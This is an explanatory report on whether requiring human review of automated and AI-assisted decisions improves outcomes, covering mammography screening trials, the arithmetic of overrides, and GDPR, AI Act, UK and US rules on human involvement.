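# Human review of automated decisions: whether requiring it improves outcomes, and whether AI-assisted decisions contain fewer errors

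## Four ways to divide a decision between a person and a machine

Human review of automated decisions means that a person makes, approves or can reverse a decision that a computer system helped produce. Governments, hospitals and companies use such systems to assess benefit claims, read medical images, screen job applicants and approve loans. Many laws require a person to take part in these decisions, largely in the hope that they will catch the machine's mistakes. Critics doubt that people can do this reliably, and some argue that people who overrule an accurate machine make the decisions worse.

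A related question is whether AI advice helps doctors, judges and caseworkers make fewer errors than they would alone. People often cite evidence on one question in arguments about the other. But a trial can show that radiologists do better with software without testing whether the software would do better alone. Separating the two questions requires some terms and a little arithmetic.

### The four arrangements

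Breast cancer screening programmes, for example, use X-ray images called mammograms to look for early cancer. For each mammogram, a person or a machine has to decide whether to call the woman back for more tests or tell her that the scan is clear.

In an *unaided decision*, people read the scan without AI output. Most organised programmes in Europe have two radiologists read each scan and usually send disagreements to a consensus meeting or an arbitrator, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026) describes.

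In an *assisted decision*, a person decides after seeing the AI's advice, score or draft. The Swedish MASAI trial, the first randomised trial of AI in a mammography screening programme, worked this way. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), the software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and gave them decision support as they read.

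In a *reviewed decision*, the AI produces the answer, "recall" or "clear", and a radiologist must approve or reverse it before the letter goes out. This differs from an assisted decision only in that the person doesn't have to form an answer, just accept one.

In an *automated decision*, the AI's output takes effect with no person involved in the individual case. One screening trial, which OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarises, tested a mixture. Its AI strategy labelled 19,917 low-risk scans normal without human review and sent the other 11,384 to two radiologists with AI support. Nearly two thirds of the decisions under that strategy were therefore automated and the rest assisted. (The trial also put every scan through ordinary double reading, for comparison.)

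England launched a much larger trial, EDITH, in November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women due to take part over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, lists three arms. In one, two experts read the scans without AI. In another, the AI looks for missed cancers after the expert has read the scan. In the last, the AI rates the scan as high or low risk before the expert reads it. According to the University of Warwick, a human expert will read every image and human arbitration will settle the result. Both AI arms are therefore assisted decisions that differ in when the expert receives the AI's advice.

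### In the loop and on the loop

Much of the debate uses different terms. A person "in the loop" takes part in each individual decision, so the term covers both assisted and reviewed decisions. A person "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in only when needed. A radiologist who watches a stream of automatic results and occasionally pulls one out is on the loop, and the results that nobody pulls out are automated decisions.

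Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the image of a loop hides important differences, such as whether the machine waits for approval or acts unless someone stops it. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify arrangements more precisely, by what the person's answer can change. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the process run or stop it. In an "endpoint action", the machine does its work and hands it to the person once, and the person's answer becomes the output. In an "involved interaction", the person and the machine pass the work back and forth.

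Being able to stop a decision is different from being able to correct it. A radiologist who can only stop the machine can block a wrong "clear" letter but cannot order a recall. Stopping also takes less skill. Chiodo and colleagues point out that someone who must correct the output has to be about as capable as the machine at the original task, while someone who may only abort just has to recognise that something has gone wrong. In screening, however, aborting leaves the patient without a result, so somebody still has to read the scan.

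An arrangement can also drift from one kind into another while the rules stay the same. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a decision is in effect automated if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Some authors call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS gives the example of police in Durham, England, who in 2017 deployed a tool that sorted suspects by risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say and frequently followed the tool. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of quasi-automation, since an officer who checked every score carefully would also agree with a good tool most of the time. The worrying case is *nominal review*, where the reviewer lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change the result.

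### What counts as an error

A screening reader can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm. *Sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whose scans the reader flags. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer whose scans the reader clears. Any reader can raise sensitivity while lowering specificity by flagging more scans, or do the reverse by flagging fewer.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compared Google's mammography system with the first human reader on 115,973 scans from five British screening services, using 39 months of follow-up to establish who had cancer. The AI had higher sensitivity than the reader (0.541 against 0.437) but lower specificity (0.943 against 0.952), so both numbers are needed to compare them. The AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first reader found 7.54. Together with the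 sensitivities, these rates imply that about 17 in every 1,000 women had cancer.

These figures give an accuracy, the share of all scans classified correctly, of roughly 94.3% for the human reader and 93.6% for the AI. The AI looks slightly worse by this measure even though it found more cancers. When a condition is rare, accuracy depends mostly on avoiding false alarms. A rule that called every scan clear would therefore score higher than both, at about 98.3%, without finding any cancers.

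Whether the AI was better in that comparison depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Per 1,000 women, it found about 1.8 more cancers and raised about 9 more false alarms, or five false alarms for each extra cancer. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), missed cancers (low sensitivity) lead to more cancers surfacing between screenings and less effective treatment, while false alarms (low specificity) lead to anxiety and unnecessary, sometimes invasive, procedures. Most people would probably accept five false alarms to find one more cancer, but they might well refuse the same ratio in a benefit fraud check, where a false alarm can cost an innocent family its income.

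Errors also differ in their pattern. *Bias* is error that leans one way, as when a radiologist consistently recalls too many women for further tests. Unfairness to a group is bias in that group's cases. *Noise* is variation in the answers given to the same case, whether by two people or by one person on different days. When two radiologists disagree about a scan, at least one of them is wrong, so the disagreement shows that the process is noisy even if nobody knows which one it is.

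For numerical judgements, the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance, which measures noise. Suppose a patient's true risk is 10%. Readers who all answer 14% have a bias of 4 points and no noise. If readers instead alternate between 6% and 14%, their answers are noisy but average 10%, so they have no bias. The average squared error is 16 in both groups. Averaging the answers of two independent readers reduces noise, but not any bias they share. An algorithm that always returns the same score for the same image has no noise of this kind, but any bias it has recurs in every hospital that installs it. Adding a human reviewer may offset some of that bias, but it also reintroduces noise.

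All of this assumes that a decision has a right answer. A scan has one, even if it takes years of follow-up to learn it. But there may be no answer that everyone accepts on whether a candidate deserved a job, or whether a family's hardship was severe enough for a discretionary payment. The same problem arises in more routine work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found, in user studies of people checking an AI agent's answers, that participants' criteria for a correct answer were subjective and changed. In such cases researchers have to measure a substitute, such as agreement with a panel of experts, and a reviewer who disagrees with the panel for good reasons is counted as wrong. Researchers can still measure noise by having two people judge the same case.

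### Two baselines

Whether human review helps depends on what it is compared with. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes two standards for success. The person and the AI together may have to do better than the AI alone, or they may only have to do at least as well as the person would without AI.

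Schlicker and colleagues' own experiment shows that a person overseeing an AI can do better than the AI alone but worse than an unaided person. Forty-eight participants, over a third of them final-year medical students and the rest practising physicians, classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI that the researchers made steadily less accurate. While the AI was right 90% of the time, the participants scored only 81%. They did better than the AI only when its accuracy dropped to 60%, 50% and finally zero, and they still scored 58% when all its answers were wrong. But in those same three blocks they did worse than the unaided baseline, which came from the half of the group who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. A laboratory task with an AI that fails completely within 40 recordings is an extreme case, and the exact scores are unlikely to hold in other settings.

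The right baseline depends on what an agency would realistically do otherwise. If it would let the system decide alone, the reviewer has to improve on the system. If it would have no system, the comparison is with an unaided person. EDITH has a human-only arm but no AI-only arm, so it can show whether AI helps radiologists but not whether radiologists improve on the AI.

Researchers use *augmentation* for a combination of person and machine that beats the person alone, and *synergy* for one that beats either alone. In a meta-analysis that Wilson and colleagues cite, combinations on average fell short of synergy.

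### When an override helps

For yes-or-no decisions, human review raises accuracy only if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. This follows from two identities in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025). The machine's accuracy is the share of all decisions in which its output is right, whether the person follows or overrides it. Final accuracy is the share in which the person follows a right output or overrides a wrong one. The gain from review is the difference between the two, which equals the share of decisions with correct overrides minus the share with incorrect ones.

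To see what that demands, let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *c* the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong output, and *f* the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one. Then

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

and review beats the machine only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *af*. Put differently, *c* divided by *f* must exceed *a* divided by (1 − *a*). With a machine that is right 80% of the time, the reviewer must be more than four times as likely to fix a wrong output as to spoil a right one. At 90% the ratio is nine, and at 99% it is ninety-nine.

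The following calculation uses illustrative figures for 1,000 cases. A reviewer corrects 40% of the machine's wrong outputs and makes 5% of the right ones wrong, while a person working without the machine gets 750 cases right.

| Machine's accuracy | Person alone | Machine alone | Errors the reviewer corrects | Right outputs the reviewer spoils | Machine with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 750 | 600 | 160 | 30 | 730 |
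| 0.8 | 750 | 800 | 80 | 40 | 840 |
| 0.9 | 750 | 900 | 40 | 45 | 895 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. When the machine's accuracy is 0.9, it makes so few errors that the reviewer changes five more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. Review still produces 145 more correct decisions than the unaided person, and someone who looked only at that comparison would call it a great success. At 0.8, review beats both the person and the machine. At 0.6, review results in 130 fewer errors than the machine makes alone, but the unaided person would do better still. With these values of *c* and *f*, review beats both only when the machine's accuracy is between about 0.64 and 0.89.

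Neither *c* nor *f* is very informative without the other, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but also overturns every correct answer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that studies must measure both how often people catch AI errors and how often they leave correct output alone. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI that grades teaching videos, experts objected to 44% of planted errors and to 10% of correct outputs, though they often left their own ratings unchanged. If every objection had led to an override, and every override of an error had corrected it, review would have reduced errors only for a machine less than about 81% accurate.

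Published rates of "over-reliance" are not a substitute for *c*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as the share of initial disagreements between person and AI in which the person had the right answer, saw wrong advice and switched. This leaves out cases where the person would have made the machine's mistake on their own, which a reviewer also lets through.

The override rate is no better as a guide to quality. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine a machine that is right in seven cases out of ten and a person who follows it in seven. The final number of correct decisions can be four, six, eight or ten, depending on which seven the person follows. The rate is conclusive only at the extremes. If a machine is 90% accurate, a reviewer who overrides more than a fifth of its outputs must be less accurate than the machine, because at most a tenth of the outputs are wrong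 and more than half of the overrides must therefore be mistakes.

The table's weakest assumption is that the reviewer's performance doesn't change as the machine improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that better accuracy makes the remaining errors rarer, and that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so *c* may well fall as *a* rises. If *c* fell to 0.3 at an accuracy of 0.9, review would result in 15 fewer correct decisions instead of five fewer. But a reviewer who comes to trust a good machine may also spoil fewer right answers. If both rates reach zero, review changes none of the machine's decisions. The number of decisions can change too. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency whose error rate halves while AI triples the applications it receives, so that harmful approvals rise by half.

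### When the two mistakes differ in cost

The condition above treats every error alike. To drop that assumption, count missed cancers and false alarms separately and let one missed cancer weigh as much as *w* false alarms. Review then helps if

*w* × (misses corrected − misses created) + (false alarms corrected − false alarms created)

is greater than zero. A reviewer creates a miss by dismissing a cancer the machine had flagged, and a false alarm by recalling a healthy woman the machine had cleared.

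When the machine's accuracy is 0.9, the reviewer corrects 40 outputs and spoils 45. In both of the following cases, *w* is ten. If all 40 corrections are cancers the machine missed and all 45 spoiled outputs are healthy women recalled unnecessarily, review saves the equivalent of 355 false alarms, even though it lowers accuracy. If instead the 40 corrections only remove false alarms, and the spoiled outputs are 10 cancers the reviewer dismissed and 35 new false alarms, the gain is 40 and the loss is 135, a net loss equivalent to 95 false alarms. (Screening would find far fewer cancers than this in 1,000 women, but the calculation is the same.) The reviewer's *c* and *f* are identical in the two cases, so a study that reports only overall accuracy would show the same result for both.

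Some defenders of human review weight errors this way. Chiodo and colleagues say they care more about preventing harm than about average performance, which amounts to giving a few grave errors a very large *w*. On those terms, a reviewer who lowers accuracy can be worth having, provided they catch the grave errors and do not add new ones.

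## What the law requires of the human reviewer

The main laws on human review cover whether a person takes part in the decision, what that person can see and change, and whether people affected by the decision can ask for someone to reconsider it. They set no standard for how often reviewers correct wrong outputs or overturn correct ones, the two rates on which the arithmetic above depends.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

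The EU's central rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

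In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) read this right as a ban, so an organisation that takes such a decision breaks the law even if the person concerned never objects. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Tighter limits apply to health data and other sensitive data. A screening programme that let software send "clear" letters on its own would therefore probably need either the women's explicit consent or a specific law.

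Anyone subject to an automated decision under the contract or consent exception can obtain human intervention afterwards, give their point of view and contest the result. The court held that national laws authorising automated decisions must provide at least the same rights.

Article 22 does not define "solely" or describe what the person who intervenes must do. In 2018, the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines that partly fill this gap. Under the guidelines, human involvement must be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. These requirements do not cover the accuracy of the review, so a reviewer can meet them even if most of their overrides are wrong.

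### When a score counts as the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA ruling, after a German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but cited trade secrecy and would not disclose the factors or their weights. It also argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

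The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The judges also wanted to close a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

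A loan officer's signature on the refusal therefore does not take the score outside Article 22. However, the ruling doesn't define "strongly", and the judges tied their reasoning to a situation with three parties, so it is less clear how the ruling applies when a bank calculates its own score and its own staff act on it.

The test also measures the score's influence, not the quality of the human check. If a bank's officers examined every file carefully but still refused nearly everyone with a low score because the score is reliable, the score would still seem to play the determining role under the court's reasoning. If they overrode it more often, it would become less decisive, whether or not they were right to. A company that wanted to stay outside Article 22 would then have a reason to encourage overrides even if they made its decisions worse.

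If SCHUFA makes the decision, the right to human intervention requires SCHUFA to supply the reviewer, who can correct the score but can't grant the loan.

The court addressed accuracy in one place, where it said that national laws authorising automated decisions must require organisations to use appropriate statistical procedures, correct inaccuracies and minimise the risk of errors. These duties apply to the automated processing, and the court set no comparable standard for the person who intervenes.

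### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of three conditions under which organisations may take them. These are the existing exceptions, but the text adds that a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it.

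The Commission says its proposal is meant to provide legal certainty. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification*, a position paper from a network of European digital rights groups, argues that the proposal weakens protection by turning a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services.

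The change to the contract exception looks more important than the change from "right" to "may". The Commission's version still allows automated decisions *only* under the listed conditions, which is close to how the court already reads Article 22. But a lender could no longer lose the contract exception simply because a loan officer could have made the decision. Today, someone could challenge almost any use of the exception on that ground, because a person could make almost any of these decisions.

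The Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the rewrite in its first draft, in February 2026, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), proposed changing the article again. It restored the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions, but its preamble kept the Commission's point that an organisation may automate a decision that a human could also take.

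The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that talks with the European Parliament can begin only once the Parliament has settled its own position. That may take some time. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the package's privacy provisions. The original Article 22 still applies in December 2026.

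The Commission's proposal would also let organisations refuse some requests for access to personal data as abusive. This matters for human review because people can't contest a decision if they don't know how an organisation reached it. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes the package weakens the data rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

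### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the design of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, policing, migration, essential services and the courts, and some in regulated products such as medical devices. The provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The article doesn't generally require a person to decide each case, so having someone "on the loop", who monitors the system and can step in, may be enough. The system must enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

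Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. For example, if screening software misses more cancers in dense breast tissue, the radiologist should know that. Article 14 doesn't specify how well overseers must understand the system. A radiologist who knows the software's general weaknesses also can't tell from that alone which scans it has misread.

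Overseers must be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The act stresses this for assisted decisions, where a system gives information or recommendations to a human decision-maker. Because the duty concerns awareness of the bias rather than resistance to it, a provider could arguably meet it with an on-screen warning and some training material. Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to test whether overseers who have seen the warning catch more errors.

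The reviewer must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 7 out of 10 might mean a 70% chance of cancer, or only that the scan looks more suspicious than most. A reviewer who confuses the two could override a correct output.

Reviewers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The act sets no standard for how well they use this power.

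Reviewers must also be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar. This requirement suits a robot better than screening or a benefits office, where someone would still have to decide the case after the system stopped.

Article 14 adds a requirement for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. The act doesn't specify how independent the two checks must be. If both people look at the same misleading photograph, they may well make the same mistake.

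Article 26 of the act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Amendments adopted in 2026 weakened a more general rule that staff who work with AI should have a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that organisations now only have to support the development of that literacy and need not guarantee any particular level.

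The same amendments, which the EU published on 24 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14. They were due to start applying in August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to assess claims for essential services
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, or which is itself such a product

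According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), stand-alone systems already on the market before the December 2027 date come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recruiter could therefore keep using an older, unmodified screening tool indefinitely without Article 14 applying to it, while a welfare agency would have until 2030 to comply.

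### The UK, Colorado and California

The UK has largely replaced its ban with safeguards. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D (Eduverse, *Automated individual decision-making*). Since February 2026, organisations have been allowed to make most significant decisions by machine alone, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

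Unlike the EU text, the UK act also defines when a decision is solely automated, which is when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations have to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already said in its guidance on AI that for involvement to be meaningful, reviewers should actively check a recommendation rather than apply it routinely, weigh it against other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. Like the EU guidelines, this guidance describes a good process but does not specify how many errors it should catch.

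California's privacy regulator has written a more precise test into its rules on automated decision-making technology. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A person counts as involved only if they

- know how to interpret and use the output,
- review and analyse it along with other relevant information, and
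- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A business whose staff meet all three conditions falls outside these rules. Other businesses must give notice before they use the technology, explain on request how they used it, and generally let people opt out. In many cases they can offer an appeal to a qualified human reviewer instead of the opt-out. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these duties.

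California treats health insurance more strictly. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software may not deny, delay or modify care for reasons of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional can make that decision, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The prohibition doesn't cover approvals, so insurers appear to remain free to automate them. In terms of the earlier calculation, lawmakers weighted wrongful denials much more heavily than wrongful approvals.

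Colorado's 2024 AI act gave people a right to appeal adverse "consequential" decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, with human review if technically feasible. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 it appears to have replaced the act with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027 and keeps a form of human review where commercially reasonable. If so, neither version yet requires any company to provide human review.

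### Three kinds of requirement

These rules fall into three kinds, and several laws contain more than one.

| Requirement | Examples | When a person takes part | Proof that review works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on fully automated decisions | GDPR Article 22(1); California's SB 1120 | Before the decision takes effect | None required |
| Duty to design for oversight | AI Act Article 14 | During use, not necessarily in each case | Provider must show that people can oversee the system effectively, but no error rate applies |
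| Right to review afterwards | GDPR Article 22(3); the UK's safeguards; California's appeal option; Colorado's appeal | After the decision, if someone asks | None required |

A ban on fully automated decisions requires a person to review every case it covers, including the easy ones. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the reviewer therefore has to exceed the nine-to-one ratio calculated earlier to reduce errors. Lawmakers can also have reasons for a ban that don't depend on this ratio, such as a belief that people are owed a human decision.

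When people must request a review, the machine may be less accurate in the cases reviewed, because those who contest a decision often have some reason to think it wrong. If it is right in only 60% of these cases, the reviewer needs a ratio of just 1.5. But review on request misses errors that nobody contests, including wrongful approvals, which claimants have no reason to challenge. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 100 claimants and wrongly approves another 100. If 20 of those refused ask for a review and the reviewer corrects half of their cases, 190 of the 200 errors remain.

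The AI Act comes closest to requiring proof that human oversight works. Providers must show that their systems comply with Article 14, and a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that oversight is "effective". Technical standards may eventually specify the evidence required, but delays in writing them were one reason for the new deadlines. Under Article 15, providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but they have no matching duty to state how accurate decisions are after a person has reviewed them.

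The GDPR's general accountability rule requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. A regulator could use it to ask how long reviewers spend on each case, what they see and how often they change the result. Such records can reveal rubber-stamping, but not whether the changes were right. SB 1120 requires insurers to review their software's performance and outcomes periodically and revise it to improve accuracy, but it doesn't require them to measure how often the physicians catch the software's mistakes.

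## The case for requiring a human decision-maker

Laws that require a human decision-maker but set no accuracy standard make more sense if accuracy isn't the only reason to want a human. Supporters give four main reasons for the requirement. People notice facts that the system never received. Anyone facing a serious decision is owed someone who can hear them and explain the decision. Someone has to answer for the decision. The people it affects must be able to challenge it and get it changed.

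Only the argument from accuracy depends on people making fewer errors than machines. The other arguments could hold even if machines were proven to make fewer errors, but they support different rules. The strongest form of the argument from respect requires a person to make every decision it covers, though its defenders apply it only when the stakes are high. The arguments from responsibility and contest mostly call for an explanation, a working appeal and people with real power over the system.

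### Accuracy

Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when someone looked into the result. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and treats it as perhaps the most powerful illustration of the worry about machine decisions.

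Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on data that is easy to quantify and leave out qualitative facts. For example, a score based on payment history might not reflect that a tenant missed the rent because she was in hospital.

Machine errors also repeat. Suppose three landlords each wrongly reject 10% of good tenants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will reject only one good tenant in 1,000. If they use the same screening software, all three will reject one in ten. The average error rate is the same, but the shared software shuts the same people out everywhere. (Landlords can share prejudices too, so the real difference is probably smaller.)

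Huq replies that machine learning will often make fewer mistakes than most people on tasks that both can do. If a tool leaves out an important fact, its owner can add it for everyone at once, whereas it is harder to get thousands of officials to consider it. He also gives an example in which human discretion apparently made things worse. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines, a simple kind of algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places. Huq concedes that such differences don't by themselves prove that the system is flawed.

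Solove and Matsumi themselves accept that people often review algorithmic output badly. Taylor's case shows that a person can catch an error, but not how many correct decisions the same person would wrongly overturn. If a machine working alone were shown to make fewer and less harmful errors than any arrangement that includes a person, the accuracy argument would have little support.

### Respect

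The philosopher John Tasioulas (2024) opens *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, a chapter on AI judges, with Plato's comparison between a doctor who only treats patients and one who also uses persuasion to keep them cooperative. Both may cure the patient, but Plato's speaker thinks the persuasive doctor is far better. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Tasioulas notes that people value trial by their peers even if a legal expert would decide better. Even if AI gave better outcomes, he says, it would remain an open question whether it could justify its decisions, answer for them, and show the solidarity possible when one human judges another.

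Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, bases the argument on "recognition respect", which people are owed simply because they are human moral agents. She argues that a judge who sends someone to prison for life should understand what the sentence means for that person, endorse it and feel its weight. A machine can't do this, in her view, even if it reaches the same sentence as the best human judge, and an official who merely reports the machine's answer doesn't do it either. Her argument therefore counts against nominal review as much as against full automation.

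She would apply the right only to some high-stakes decisions, probably those about liberty, health and relationships, and wants public debate to settle which ones. She would also let people choose an AI judge.

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) makes the related argument that in a democracy, those who judge should be liable to be judged in turn. According to a review in Jotwell, the paper holds that decision-makers need this vulnerability to appreciate how serious a decision is for the people it affects. On this view, robot judges would be acceptable once there were robot defendants. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) adds that swapping roles makes mercy possible, and that mercy could not be automated even in principle.

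Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role reversal is a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. For example, if its purpose is to stop judges from being careless, a machine that is never careless might not need it.

### Huq's objections to the respect argument, and some replies

Huq doubts that human decisions are more dignified. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may go through someone's failings in public, take a dislike to them and rank them within minutes. An impersonal machine could spare people that treatment.

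He also points out that governments often act without giving reasons, as when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. In his view, machine decisions have reasons behind them, because people chose the tool's goals and data. Mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it. He suggests that the remaining case for a human decision-maker may be "little more than an aesthetic preference" for dealing with a person, which our children may not share.

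The legal scholar Cary Coglianese goes further in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, predicting that people may eventually demand a right to *machine* decisions. He mentions that people who use eBay's automated tool for settling disputes are apparently more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. But disputes over online purchases are well outside the cases Susienka has in mind.

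Her argument also suggests an answer to the example of the busy office. The rushed official fails to show respect too, and Susienka would rather improve how people treat each other than give up on it. (She lists Huq as an advocate of a right to a human decision, although he rejects a general right of this kind.)

Governments often give no reasons for their decisions, but this is weak evidence that they don't owe any. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) argues that reasons may matter even more when no appeal is possible, because they give people grounds for public criticism. The reasons designers had when they built a tool may also explain its general rule but not why the rule went against a particular claimant.

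Huq admits in a footnote that he can't fully answer the claim that a state's moral authority depends on letting people take part in decisions about them, though he doesn't find the claim compelling.

Huq and Susienka are closer on trials than they first appear. Huq thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical element, which would exclude them from much of what courts do. He defends them mainly for high-volume predictions, such as those in welfare, hiring and bail. But his limit on their use depends on what machines can do, so it could change as they improve, while Susienka's would not.

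*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) objects that fully automated decisions usually ignore further information about the person and that algorithms cannot give reasons. Both objections are now weaker because current language models can read a claimant's account and write a reasoned reply, though the reasons they write may not be what produced the decision.

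Susienka's argument still applies if the machine is accurate and gives reasons for its decisions. Its weakness is that Susienka doesn't specify how many extra errors are acceptable for the sake of respect. If human judges wrongly jailed 30 of every 1,000 defendants and a machine wrongly jailed 20, giving all 1,000 a human judge would mean wrongly jailing ten more people. Susienka accepts that the trade-off may sometimes favour the machine.

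### Responsibility

*Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) describes how AI takes over tasks once done by people who could be held accountable for them. So many people design, build and run an AI system that it may be hard to say who is accountable when it harms someone.

This is a good reason to make somebody answerable, but that person needn't decide each case. A minister can answer for a benefits system without reading every claim, as ministers already do when their staff make the decisions. It matters more that the minister can change the system and that people harmed by it can get redress. A reviewer who has to approve hundreds of outputs a day may just take the blame for a system they don't control.

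Susienka argues that someone must take responsibility for correct decisions too, which brings the argument back to respect. She also worries that a society that automates sentencing could lose the habit of questioning its laws, because a judge who has to impose a harsh sentence may start to question the law behind it. But people could keep that habit by deciding some of the cases.

### Contest

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticizes work on human oversight for concentrating on the professional using the system. Ji's central question is whether the person affected can still understand, question and change the decision. Even a careful reviewer doesn't make that possible if they never hear from the person affected.

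A white paper from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI (2024) proposes a "qualified" right to a human decision. This right would forbid AI from making some decisions and, for others, let people opt out or appeal to a human after the AI has decided.

Huq thinks that even appeals can do harm. Alongside the Catherine Taylors, he imagines "Elizabeth Taylors", people the system rightly refused who appeal anyway and sometimes win. In a later essay in Psyche, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, his example is wealthy parents who get their children's low grades raised even though the grades were correct.

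Whether this makes appeals harmful depends on what share of them are justified. Suppose 200 people appeal, and the reviewer grants 60% of the justified appeals and 20% of the unjustified ones. If 50 are justified, the reviewer corrects 30 errors and creates 30 new ones. If 80 are justified, the reviewer corrects 48 and creates 24. Appeals could be worth having even in the first case, since wrongly refusing someone a home is usually worse than wrongly granting one.

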